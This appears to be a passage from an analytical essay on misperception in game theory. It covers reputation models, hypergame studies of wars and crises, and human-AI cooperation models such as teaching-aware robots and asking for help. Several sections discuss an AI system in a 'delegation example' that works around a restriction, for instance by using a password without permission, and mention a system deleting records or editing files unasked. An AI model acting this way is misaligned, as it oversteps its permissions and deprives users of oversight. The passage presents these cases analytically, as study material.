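If A ever departs from Tit-for-Tat, B learns that A is an ordinary player, and both defect from then on. With the payoffs from the arms race, an ordinary A can therefore get 5 for at most one round, followed by 1 per round. B can try cooperating until A defects. If A is ordinary, B has one bad round, but if A really plays Tit-for-Tat, B gets 3 per round instead of 1. When enough rounds remain, even a small δ makes the attempt worthwhile. An ordinary A who copies B's moves always ends up with nearly the same total as B, so A also does better by continuing to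 copy them.

With these payoffs, an ordinary A is certain to imitate Tit-for-Tat as long as more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain. If δ is 10%, that is 62 rounds. Kreps and colleagues also show that, if we leave out equilibria that another equilibrium improves on, both players cooperate whenever more than 63 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they cooperate for at least the first 937. The limit on the number of rounds with any defection depends on δ but not on the length of the game, and the true number may be much smaller.

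Stein's argument still holds, because a party in the repeated game has no dominant strategy. Defecting is best against someone who always defects, but cooperating for most of the game is best against Tit-for-Tat.

The model is a game with Harsanyi's types and a shared prior, meaning that both players know the true odds. B's belief is therefore correct given what B knows, and B's doubt is not strictly a misperception. It would be a misperception if B believed in the 10% chance when no Tit-for-Tat player existed. If A knew about that false belief, both would act as before, and the error would benefit both. If A thought B had no doubts, A would defect from the first round and the benefit would disappear.

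Cooperation can survive even if B knows that A is an ordinary player. As long as A isn't sure that B knows, A keeps imitating Tit-for-Tat, and B pretends to be fooled because B does better that way. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can also make cooperation possible.

The kind of doubt matters, however. Suppose B's only doubt is whether A prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, and everyone knows that B prefers to exploit. If A is an ordinary player who also prefers to exploit, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. If both sides have this doubt about each other, there is an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there are others without it. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely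 Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

### Misjudging how much a partner cares

A party can also be wrong about whether its partner cares about it. Kawabe and Kobayashi (2010), in *Different Types of Misperception regarding Benevolence*, study players who each value the other's overall wellbeing as well as their own private payoff. If *u* is a player's private payoff and *b* is their benevolence, a number between 0 and 1, overall utility is

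*U*<sub>A</sub> = *u*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> = *u*<sub>B</sub> + *b*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub>.

Solving the two equations for A gives

*U*<sub>A</sub> = (*u*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>A</sub>*u*<sub>B</sub>) / (1 − *b*<sub>A</sub>*b*<sub>B</sub>).

B's benevolence appears only in the denominator, so if A misjudges it, all of A's utilities grow or shrink by the same factor and A's preferences stay the same. But misjudging B's private payoffs can change A's preferences. For example, someone who wants to please a friend and wrongly thinks the friend loves opera will want to buy opera tickets.

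Kawabe and Kobayashi suggest that many applications can therefore ignore a partner's benevolence. Their own example shows the danger in this. A good-natured man deals with a swindler, and the private payoffs are:

| | Swindler tricks him | Swindler is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Man trusts** | 1, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Man doesn't trust** | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |

The man's benevolence is 1/2 and the swindler's is close to 0, so the swindler does better by tricking him in either case. Suppose the man thinks the swindler's benevolence is also 1/2. He then calculates that a swindler he trusts gets an overall utility of 6 from tricking him and about 6.67 from being honest. He may therefore trust the swindler and get a private payoff of 1 instead of 3. The error affects his choice by changing what he expects the swindler to do, while what he wants stays the same.

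### Conditions for help and for harm

A wrong picture affects the outcome only if it changes what someone does. The person who changes course may be the one with the wrong picture or someone who is responding to it. It helps cooperation under either of these conditions:

- **No temptation:** It keeps a party from using an option that the other side would otherwise have to guard against.
- **Mutual restraint:** It leads both sides to cooperate or give way when they otherwise might not.

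It harms cooperation under either of these:

- **Needless defection:** It leads a party to defect against a partner who would have cooperated in return.
- **Exposure:** It leaves a party open to an action that benefits the other side, and the other side either expects no defence or would take that action anyway.

The table applies these conditions to the examples. Where it gives one number, that is the payoff of the party with the wrong picture.

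| Example | Condition | Payoffs with the wrong picture | Payoffs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, neither side aware of the workaround | No temptation | 4, 3 | 8/3, 8/3 |
| Delegation, only the person unaware | Exposure | 0, 4 | 8/3, 8/3 |
| Chicken, each wrongly thinks the other is bound to arm | Mutual restraint | 3, 3 | 5/3, 5/3 |
| Long repeated prisoner's dilemma, B wrongly thinks A may be playing Tit-for-Tat and A knows it | Mutual restraint | Close to 3 each per round | 1 each per round |
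| Assurance game, two willing partners distrust each other | Needless defection | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Person who defects against an AI system that copies their moves | Needless defection | 1 per round | 3 per round, after the first |
| Assurance game, trust in a partner who always defects | Exposure | 0 | 2 |
| Good-natured man and swindler | Exposure | 1 | 3 |
| Single prisoner's dilemma, either side misreads the other | None, because nobody's choice changes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

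Two cases are harder to classify. When only one nation in the game of chicken thinks the other is bound to arm, the mistake prevents a war but lowers that nation's payoff by 2/3 of a point compared with the mixed equilibrium. In the level 1 version of the delegation example, the person is vulnerable to the workaround but loses nothing on average, because the system expects some checks.

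## What hypergame studies of past conflicts show

The examples so far used invented or simplified payoffs to show how each theory works. Hypergame analysts have also studied real events, most often wars and international crises in which one side did something the other had not prepared for.

### The fall of France

The best-known case is Bennett and Dando's 1979 study of the German invasion of France in 1940. The French high command expected Germany either to attack the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications on the border, or go around it to the north. Germany made its decisive attack through the Ardennes, where the French thought the terrain too difficult. The Germans crossed the River Meuse within three days, and the Allied forces collapsed. Cranfield University's *The art of organisational resilience* calls the defeat one of the great surprises of the 20th century.

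Published versions of the payoff tables differ slightly. The numbers below come from Trencsenyi's reconstruction of Bennett and Dando's model. The first number in each cell is Germany's payoff and the second is France's. They are rankings, so a higher number means only that the side prefers that outcome. This is the game the French saw:

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north |
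|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Attacking in the north is Germany's dominant strategy here. It gives Germany 4 instead of 1 if France reinforces the Maginot Line, and 3 instead of 2 if France reinforces the north. France can work this out, and its best response is to reinforce the north, which gives it 2 instead of 1. In the only equilibrium, both armies meet in the north.

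The Germans saw a third attack, and a French counter-attack that could meet it:

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the Germans expected France to reinforce the north, their best response was to attack through the Ardennes. Both sides made these moves, which gave Germany its highest payoff in the table (5) and France its lowest (0).

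If France had seen the whole table, Germany would still have had no reason to attack the Maginot Line, because attacking in the north was better for it whatever France did. Against the other two attacks, preparing to counter-attack in the Ardennes was at least as good for France as reinforcing the north. Germany would then have attacked in the north, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2 in the Ardennes. This is the only pure equilibrium of the full game, and its payoffs, 3 for Germany and 2 for France, are the ones France had expected. The French troops near the Ardennes would have deterred an attack there without having to fight.

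Brumley's thesis *HYPANT* (2003), which presents a program for analysing hypergames, reports Bennett and Dando's view that the French plan could not be faulted using game theory. The plan had an answer to every attack the French had listed. The mistake was in the list, and more careful reasoning from the same list would have led to the same plan.

According to Brumley, the French disregarded an attack through the Ardennes because they believed it was infeasible. A table that leaves out the row for this attack can't show whether they had ruled it out or never thought of it. The difference would have mattered to anyone trying to warn them, because an officer who has never thought of a route only needs to hear of it, whereas one who has ruled it out needs evidence that tanks can get through. Kovach and colleagues note that analysts have used Vane's normal form to model the fall of France. It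 avoids the ambiguity because an option stays in the table even when its weight is zero.

The conclusion that France could have saved itself by seeing the third attack also depends on two of the analyst's choices, one of which is to give France a counter-attack. Fraser and Hipel's version of the case, which Brumley reproduces, has three German attacks but only two French moves, defending the Maginot Line and going north. In that version, Germany attacks through the Ardennes in every stable outcome, even in the game where both sides know about the route, because France has no effective response to it.

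The other choice is a tie in the table. If Germany attacks in the north, France gets 2 whether its reserves are in the north or near the Ardennes, so France loses nothing by guarding the Ardennes, and even a slight suspicion of an attack there would justify it. A more natural assumption is that moving the reserves would have weakened the north. If France lost one point and Germany gained one when Germany attacked the weakened north, and the rankings are treated as amounts, the full game has no pure equilibrium, and France gets 1.5 on average from the mixed one. France would then be right to leave the Ardennes unguarded if it thought the chance of an attack there was below one in four.

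Historians have reached a similar view of the French error without using payoff tables. According to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, May sets aside the three most common explanations of the defeat in his book on the campaign and argues that the Allies' major error was to misunderstand German intentions. This gives the hypergame account some independent support, although misunderstanding an enemy's intentions is a broader failing than not considering one route.

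### The Suez Canal

In 1956 the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser responded by nationalizing the Suez Canal. MIT's *Cascon Case SUE* describes how Britain and France, whose economic and strategic interests were at stake, planned military action while they negotiated. They invaded with Israel later that year.

*Nationalization of the Suez Canal* (Shupe, Wright and colleagues, 1980) models the nationalization as a strategic surprise by Egypt. Aljefri's *Incorporating Misperception into the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* treats the same case as a level 1 hypergame, with the United States and Britain on one side and Egypt on the other. The two Western powers did not foresee that Egypt might take over the canal. A table of the game without that option leaves out a serious consequence of withdrawing aid to Egypt.

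The nationalization could be stable in such a model only until the Western powers saw what had happened. The reanalysis finds that they then had strong reasons to escalate to retake the canal. Britain did escalate, but the United States pressed for negotiation. A model that combines the two into one player can't represent their disagreement, and it also leaves out France, which took part in the invasion.

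Wright, Shupe and colleagues, the Canadian researchers who modelled the nationalization of the Suez Canal, analyzed the invasion that followed as a separate conflict in *A Conflict Analysis of the Suez Canal Invasion of 1956* (1980). This fits Schipper's point that a discovery starts a new game.

Aljefri's method is meant to track such differences. The analyst first collects every option that any party perceives, correctly or not, into one universal set. Each party's subjective game uses part of that set, so the analyst can see which outcomes all parties recognise and which only some do. The method also allows a party to be wrong about its own options, and sorts the resulting equilibria into eight classes by the kind of misperception involved. Aljefri also applies it to a 2011 dispute over South Sudan's oil exports and to the conflict over Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam, in which at least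 one country knows that another is mistaken.

### The Normandy landings

In the France and Suez cases, one side did not see all the options. Before the Allied landings of June 1944, by contrast, both sides knew that the Allies could land at Normandy or Calais and that the Germans could concentrate their defence at either. The Germans misjudged which landing the Allies preferred, an error the Allies had worked to create. For example, the Allies let the Germans find out about Allied purchases of maps of the Calais area.

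Brumley reconstructs Fraser and Hipel's model of the landings as a level 3 hypergame. With two players and three levels it contains 2³ = 8 separate games, which give the following expectations:

| Whose view | Where the Allies land | What the Germans defend |
|---|---|---|
| The Allies' view | Normandy | Calais |
| The Germans' view | Calais | Calais |
| The Allies' view, as the Germans imagined it | Calais | Normandy |
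| What happened | Normandy | Calais |

The Germans thought the Allies were using a false attack on Normandy to draw troops away from Calais. They also thought they had fooled the Allies into believing the diversion was working. The model predicts that the Allies land at Normandy while the Germans concentrate their defence at Calais, which is what happened.

The prediction is less impressive once we look at the rankings behind it. The program finds the overall outcome by combining each side's own ranking in its own game, so the other six games have no effect on it. These are the two rankings for the four outcomes in which both sides act, out of nine in all:

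| Outcome | Allies' ranking | Germany's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Land at Normandy, defend Calais | 1st | 3rd |
| Land at Normandy, defend Normandy | 3rd | 8th |
| Land at Calais, defend Normandy | 4th | 9th |
| Land at Calais, defend Calais | 6th | 2nd |

The Allies do better by landing at Normandy whichever place the Germans defend, so landing there is their dominant strategy. Defending Calais is likewise dominant for the Germans, so the outcome is that the Allies land at Normandy while the Germans defend Calais.

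But the German ranking can't describe what Germany actually wanted. It puts defending Calais against a landing at Normandy far above defending Normandy against the same landing. No German commander who knew the Allies would land at Normandy would have preferred to defend Calais. The analysts seem to have turned a false belief (the Allies will land at Calais) into a preference (defend Calais regardless). If the ranking had put defending the actual landing site first, Germany's choice would have depended on where it expected the landing, and the model would have shown what the deception achieved. With the ranking they used, Germany would defend Calais even if nobody had deceived it.

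### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Fraser and Hipel modelled the crisis both as a single game and as a hypergame at levels 1 and 2. Brumley reproduces the single game, in which neither side misperceives anything.

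The United States can blockade Cuba, attack the missile sites from the air, do both or do neither. The Soviet Union can withdraw the missiles, keep them or escalate. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 outcomes, of which four matter most:

| Outcome | US ranking | Soviet ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No US action, missiles stay | 8th | 1st |
| Blockade, missiles stay | 5th | 4th |
| Blockade, missiles withdrawn | 2nd | 3rd |
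| No US action, missiles withdrawn | 1st | 2nd |

The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, for much the same reason as the full delegation game. If the missiles stay, the United States prefers a blockade. Under a blockade, the Soviet Union prefers to withdraw them. Once the missiles are gone, the United States prefers to drop the blockade, and without one the Soviet Union prefers to keep the missiles.

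Fraser and Hipel test outcomes for sequential stability, assuming that each side can foresee one response. The two outcomes that pass are those in which the missiles are removed without an attack. After the missiles are discovered, the model moves from no action to a blockade and then to a Soviet withdrawal, as happened in the crisis.

In *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Zagare (2014) objects that the analysis stops one step too early because it assumes that players look only two moves ahead. In the model, the United States keeps up the blockade after the withdrawal for fear that the Soviets would otherwise keep their missiles. But the Soviets could expect a new blockade if they kept the missiles, which would leave them worse off than if they had stuck to the withdrawal. Both sides prefer the outcome without a blockade, and the United States did in fact lift it once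 the missiles were gone.

According to Zagare, the United States settled the crisis by publicly promising not to invade Cuba and privately promising to eventually remove its missiles from Turkey. Neither promise appears among the model's 12 outcomes. An analyst's list of options can therefore be too short, just as the French list was.

The Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba did involve a misperception. On Zagare's account, the Soviets clearly expected the United States not to respond, either because it would be unwilling to use force or because it would find the missiles too late. The single game begins after the discovery, so it can't represent this mistake. Kovach and colleagues mention another hypergame study of the crisis that gives misperception and deception a central role.

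### The Falklands War

An error about preferences seems to have turned the Falklands dispute into a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. When Argentina occupied the islands on April 2, 1982, its leaders assumed that Britain would probably not try to take them back. Britain immediately sent a task force. It had recovered the islands by the middle of June, as Freedman recounts in *The South Atlantic Crisis of 1982* (1989).

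Sexton and Young (1984), in *Game tree analysis of international crises*, model the crisis as a sequence of three moves. They conclude that, under certain conditions, one error about an opponent's preferences can cause a conflict even though both players would have preferred the outcome they would have reached without it. The invented rankings below show how this can happen. Higher numbers are better.

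| Outcome | Argentina | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina does not invade | 3 | 4 |
| Argentina invades and Britain accepts it | 4 | 1 |
| Argentina invades, Britain sends a force, Argentina withdraws | 1 | 3 |
| Argentina invades, Britain sends a force, Argentina fights | 2 | 2 |

We can solve this game by working backward from the last move. If Britain sends a force, Argentina fights, because it ranks a war above a humiliating withdrawal. Britain knows this but still sends the force, because it ranks a war above losing the islands. If Argentina understands Britain's ranking, it expects 3 from leaving the islands alone and 2 from the war an invasion would start, so it does not invade.

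Now suppose the only mistake on either side is Argentina's belief that Britain would rather lose the islands than fight. Argentina invades, expecting a payoff of 4. Britain sends the force, Argentina fights, and both get 2. Without the invasion, Argentina would have had 3 and Britain 4.

The result also depends on how Argentina ranked the outcomes. If Argentina had preferred withdrawing to fighting, the same error would have led to an embarrassing retreat instead of a war. But Argentina's leaders chose to fight, even though they had weeks to reconsider while the task force crossed the Atlantic. By the time they learned of their error, they could only withdraw or fight, and both were worse for them than never having invaded.

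### Fitting a model to a known outcome

All of these models reproduce at least part of what happened, but researchers built them knowing the outcome, so a match with history is not a successful prediction.

The French case shows how much freedom the analyst has. Suppose the payoffs are fixed and the Germans knew about all three of their attacks. They might have thought that France had any one, any two or all three of its responses, so there are seven possible German views. An attack through the Ardennes is part of a pure equilibrium in only one of these views, where the Germans think France can only reinforce the north. Trencsenyi's program recovers this view, which fits Bennett and Dando's assumption that the Germans had intelligence about the French plan.

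An attack in the north is part of a pure equilibrium in five of the seven views, so the same tables would have explained a German attack there too, and more easily. The model rules out only one of Germany's three options, an attack on the Maginot Line, which none of the seven views can explain. The payoff table therefore can't show that the Germans knew the French plan, and the claim about German intelligence has to rest on documents.

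The analyst has even more freedom in choosing how each side ranks the outcomes. Brumley reran the Cuban game with a more aggressive Soviet Union and found two Nash equilibria. In one, the United States blockades Cuba and the missiles stay. In the other, the United States blockades and attacks, and the Soviets escalate. With a more aggressive United States and a more stubborn Soviet Union, the only equilibrium was a blockade with the missiles still in place. The historical outcome is not an equilibrium under either set of rankings.

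Brumley's program also reports a third equilibrium for the more aggressive Soviet Union, an air strike followed by withdrawal. The published rankings don't support it, because the Soviets would do better by keeping their missiles, and better still after the American response. Brumley acknowledges that the program sometimes makes errors of this kind. In a four-party dispute over a water project in North Dakota, it found only two of the seven equilibria that Fraser and Hipel had calculated.

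Experts also disagree about how the players actually ranked the outcomes. Zagare's review covers two models of the Cuban crisis with the same four outcomes. In one outcome, the United States launches an air strike on missiles that the Soviets refuse to withdraw. Nigel Howard ranks this as the worst outcome for both sides, while Steven Brams ranks it as the best for the United States. Both conclude that the compromise was stable, though they define stability differently. Since models with such different assumptions can reach the same known answer, reaching it gives little support to either set of assumptions.

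The choice of cases is also a problem. Kovach and colleagues explain that early analysts turned to military conflicts because misperception and missing information are common in them. France, Suez and Normandy are famous partly because they involved surprise. Such cases can show that misperception can cause disaster, but not how often it does. To estimate that, a researcher would also need ordinary disputes, including ones in which the parties misunderstood each other and nothing went wrong. This selection may partly explain why, as Stein observed, nobody credits misunderstanding with producing cooperation.

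### A different way to model surprise

Game theorists who study crises now mostly use models of incomplete information, in the tradition of Harsanyi's types. The players know all the options but are unsure of each other's preferences. Zagare reviews an early example by Harrison Wagner, in which Khrushchev learns about Kennedy's preferences as the crisis unfolds. Wagner inferred the leaders' preferences and beliefs from their actions. Zagare objects that a model built from the facts of a crisis can't also explain those facts. The same objection applies to most of the hypergame studies above.

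Zagare instead fixes the preferences in advance and uses one general model for many crises. In the Asymmetric Escalation Game, which Zagare developed with Marc Kilgour, a challenger decides whether to make a demand of a defender. The defender can concede, resist in a limited way or escalate. After limited resistance, the challenger can settle for a limited conflict or escalate. If the challenger escalates, the defender either backs down or fights an all-out war.

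The general ranking of outcomes is the same in every application. Neither side knows exactly how far the other would go, and the results depend mainly on what each side believes about that. The model has been useful for comparing three crises that began in similar ways:

- In 1908, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina. Russia was still weak after losing a war with Japan, and it believed that Austria-Hungary would fight. Russia conceded.
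- In July 1914, Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia and expected Russia to give way again. Russia partly mobilised its army instead. Austria-Hungary concluded that Russia still wouldn't go to war, and pressed on until both were in a world war.
- In 1962, the Soviet Union expected no serious response to its missiles. The blockade convinced Khrushchev that going further would probably mean war, and the crisis ended in a compromise.

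Limited resistance surprised both Austria-Hungary in 1914 and Khrushchev in 1962, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Suppose winning is worth 3 to the challenger, settling 2 and an all-out war 0. If *h* is the probability that a defender who has resisted would also fight an all-out war, then escalating is worth 3(1 − *h*), which is better than settling only if *h* is below one third. On this reading, Austria-Hungary's estimate of *h* was below one third and Khrushchev's was above it. Even allies can read the same signal differently. Germany took the Russian mobilisation as a sign that Russia would fight and urged Austria-Hungary to negotiate.

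In a model like this, a player can be surprised without having misperceived anything. Khrushchev could have correctly estimated a 10% chance of a blockade and been unlucky. A hypergame analyst who sees only that he was surprised may wrongly record a misperception.

The approach has its own weakness, because the game usually has more than one equilibrium. One in which the defender never resists always exists alongside another. The theory gives no way to choose between them, so the analyst chooses based on what the leaders believed, again after the fact. The approach's main advantage over the hypergame studies is that the analyst can't rewrite the basic rankings for each new crisis. Like other models based on Harsanyi's types, it is a poor fit for players who have never thought of an option.

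### What could apply to people and AI systems

Some of these cases are of little use for understanding cooperation. In the model of the fall of France, the two sides' payoffs add up to 5 in every cell, so whatever one side gains the other loses, and neither could have gained by correcting the other's mistake. The Allies likewise benefited from misleading the Germans about Normandy. By contrast, a person and an AI system working on the same task can often both gain if one of them corrects a misunderstanding. If they followed advice drawn from these wars, such as to hide one's plans or to assume the worst of any silence, it could do harm.

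The Cuban and Falklands crises are closer to the mixed-motive games of earlier sections, because both sides in each wanted to avoid a war. But the states were still rivals over the disputed issue, and their leaders faced each crisis only once, unlike someone who uses an AI system every day.

The cases support some lessons that don't depend on rivalry. A reasonable plan can fail because it was based on an incomplete list of options, as the French plan did. A longer list helps only if the person can act on it. In the delegation example, a person who learns about the workaround benefits only because they can check the log. If delegating were their only option, the system would still work around the restriction and they would still get 0.

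The Falklands case shows why it matters when a party discovers its mistake. Argentina learned that it had misjudged Britain only after an invasion that it couldn't undo without some loss. A person who learns that an AI system can delete customer records only after it has done so is in a similar position. The same information would have been much more useful before the task began.

A limited response is also easy to misread, as in 1914. Suppose a user objects when an AI system edits a file without asking, but lets the edit stand. The user may mean that the system should always ask, while the system acts as if the objection concerned only that file. A clear rule would make such a misreading less likely.

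Finally, what someone does may not show whether they have unusual preferences or a mistaken belief. Austria-Hungary avoided mediation throughout July 1914. It may have preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, or it may not have believed that Russia would intervene. Historians can't rerun the crisis to find out. A researcher who sees an AI system work around a restriction faces the same uncertainty, but can repeat the task and change one thing at a time, such as whether the instructions say that the user is available to answer questions. The researcher can also write down both sides' subjective games beforehand and use them to predict the result, which none of these historical studies could do.

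## Sharing a goal while misjudging the partner

Most of the trouble in the delegation example comes from a conflict of interest, because the AI system gains from an unnoticed workaround. Suppose instead that the system receives exactly the person's payoffs. When the person delegates, a workaround is then worth 0 to both, so a system that knows the payoffs asks for permission and both get 4. But the system may know what the person wants only from an instruction such as "update the customer records". If it treats every way of updating the records as equally good and the workaround is the quickest, it uses the workaround and both get 0.

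In common-payoff games like this one, nobody gains from the failure. Researchers who study these games often call the AI system a "robot", but most of their results apply equally to software.

### Acting and teaching

A robot can learn what someone wants by watching them, but the right conclusion depends on why they act as they do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who just pursues the goal, from a pedagogic one, who chooses actions to teach the robot the goal. A literal robot interprets everyone as literal, while a pedagogic robot, called "teaching-aware" below, interprets everyone as a teacher.

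In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but has to learn whether they may walk on a lawn. If the lawn is open, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a teacher always takes the lawn to show that it is open. If the lawn is closed, both people take the pavement.

Suppose the lawn is equally likely to be open or closed, and the robot sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot gives "open" a probability of (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3. A teaching-aware robot gives "open" a probability of zero, because it expects a teacher to walk on the lawn if it is open.

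Some invented payoffs show the difference this makes. The robot marks the lawn on its map as open or closed, and both sides get 4 if the mark is right and 0 if it is wrong. The robot can also ask first, which always gives the right answer but lowers the payoff by 1. Asking is best if the robot is less than 75% sure. After a walk on the pavement, the literal robot is only two thirds sure that the lawn is closed, so it asks. The teaching-aware robot marks the lawn as closed without asking. After a walk on the grass, both robots mark it as open.

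| Person | Robot | Payoff if the lawn is open | Payoff if it is closed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teaching-aware | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Teacher | Literal | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 3.5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Literal | Teaching-aware | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings come in this order in every common-payoff game, although some of them may tie. Let *H*<sub>0</sub> be the literal person and *H*<sub>1</sub> the teacher, let *R*<sub>0</sub> and *R*<sub>1</sub> be the robots that respond best to each of them, and let *U* be the shared payoff. Then

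*U*(*H*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) ≥ *U*(*H*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>0</sub>) ≥ *U*(*H*<sub>0</sub>, *R*<sub>0</sub>) ≥ *U*(*H*<sub>0</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>).

The first inequality holds because *R*<sub>1</sub> is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because *R*<sub>0</sub> is the best response to a literal person.

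The proof assumes that the person and the robot share a payoff, and that the person's teaching, even if imperfect, doesn't make things worse. If their payoffs differed, a change that helped the person could hurt the robot, and the three comparisons would no longer form a single chain.

### In what sense the literal robot is safer

The best and worst pairings both include the teaching-aware robot, so a robot that doesn't know what kind of person it faces has a better worst case if it is literal (3.25 rather than 3 in the example).

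Which robot does better on average depends on the share of people who teach. If that share is *s*, the teaching-aware robot averages 3 + *s* and the literal robot averages 3.25 + *s*/4, so the teaching-aware robot is better once more than a third of people teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) argues for teaching-aware robots by proving that they can identify a person's goal from a single move that a literal reading would leave ambiguous, provided the person is teaching and almost never makes a mistake.

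### What happened with real people

To find out how much these conditions matter, Milli and Dragan tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration and then move through a different grid. The robots had to work out from the participants' moves which of the eight sets of rules applied.

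As the theorem predicts, a teaching-aware robot with literal people did worse than a literal robot with people who were trying to teach. The literal robot also did slightly better than the teaching-aware one when people were trying to teach, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations where the simulated people followed the standard model of teaching exactly, the teaching-aware robot did better than the literal one.

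Not everyone in the teaching group taught, which partly explains the result. The teaching model described only 70% of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The teaching-aware robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. The participants also thought they were teaching another person, and people may teach robots differently.

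Giving the teaching-aware robot a model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour did not improve its guesses about the rules, although the model predicted people's moves far better. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model that predicts behaviour better can lead to worse conclusions about goals. Suppose three people have goal A and six have goal B. One of the three and two of the six take an ambiguous path, and the rest take paths that reveal their goal. A model in which a third of each group takes the ambiguous path describes this behaviour exactly. But a robot that uses this model and starts with equal odds on the two goals stays at 50% when it sees someone take that path, although two out of three people on it have goal B. A second model wrongly has two thirds of the people with goal B taking the ambiguous path. It leads the robot to the correct figure because its error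 cancels the error in the starting odds.

Some evidence suggests that language models lean towards the riskier interpretation. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models instructions that left something out. With a speaker who expected listeners to fill the gaps from context, the models did so in 89% to 98% of cases. With a speaker who didn't expect this, they often kept filling the gaps even when feedback suggested that this reading was wrong. Claude did so in 92% of such cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%.

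### Goals stated for a system that doesn't exist

People also misjudge the systems they instruct. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue that a stated goal reflects how the person expects the system to act on it, so the goal can be misleading when that expectation is wrong.

Suppose someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest tea leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor. Using them would satisfy the request, but the person expects good tea and suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

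Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a goal as a list of facts that should be true at the end. The true goal includes everything in the stated goal and possibly more. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has a plan that would achieve it but not the true goal.

The robot can't carry out the person's plan, but it can calculate how the plan would end in the world as the person imagines it. There would be tea, made with good leaves, and the robot would have used the ladder. If that outcome would give the person what they want, these facts must include every part of the true goal. If the robot can make them all true in some other way, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it asks about them one at a time, giving more weight to facts that would explain why the plan was longer than necessary. Once the person says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can get the good leaves in its own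 way.

Asking "Is that all you want?" wouldn't help, because the person can't imagine tea made without water and would never think to mention it. The robot has to name the possibility itself. The same method could help in the delegation example. Asking someone for permission to open the file is the only way the person knows to finish the task, so their picture of a finished task includes that permission. A system that reconstructed this picture could check whether the permission mattered before using the password.

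In 13 of 25 test problems, the algorithm found a suitable plan without asking any questions. It did much worse on small block-stacking problems, including one where it asked 6.4 questions on average, when asking about everything would have taken 7. The tests used simulated people whose mistaken beliefs the algorithm already knew. With real users, finding out those beliefs may be the hardest part.

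In a follow-up, *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study goals stated as a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour numerically. They prove that sometimes no reward function can both look right to the person and produce the right behaviour. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the person believes the reverse. Any reward function that looks right to the person favours the switch they think is safe, so a robot that maximises it ends up in the unsafe state.

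The example works because the reward depends only on which switch the robot presses. If the person could reward the safe state itself, a robot that knew how the switches worked would press the correct one. The example still shows why recovering the expectation behind a reward ("reach the safe state") can be better than looking for one true reward function.

### Asking when unsure which game it is

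The robots above are unsure what the person wants. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models an AI system that also faces an opponent and is unsure which game they are playing. For example, the system might be defending a computer network against an attacker. It can make one of two ordinary moves or ask a person, who knows the payoffs and has seen the attacker's move. The person picks the better move for the system with probability *p*. The attacker doesn't know that the system can ask a person, so the attacker perceives a different game.

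The condition for asking is easier to see in a simplified version. Suppose the system gives probability *r* to the first move being better by an amount *x*, and probability 1 − *r* to the second being better by *y*. Asking is better than choosing the first move if

*p*(1 − *r*)*y* > (1 − *p*)*rx*,

and better than choosing the second if

*prx* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*y*.

When *x* and *y* are equal, *p* has to be larger than both *r* and 1 − *r*, so the system should ask when the person is right more often than the system's own best guess.

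If the person is always right, the system should ask whenever it has any doubt about which move is better, because asking carries no penalty in this model. If the person chooses at random, asking is never better than choosing the move with the higher expected payoff, and if the person always picks the worse move, the system never asks. The stakes also matter. Suppose the system believes there is a 90% chance that the first move is better by 1 and a 10% chance that the second is better by 10. It should then ask anyone who is right more than about 53% of the time.

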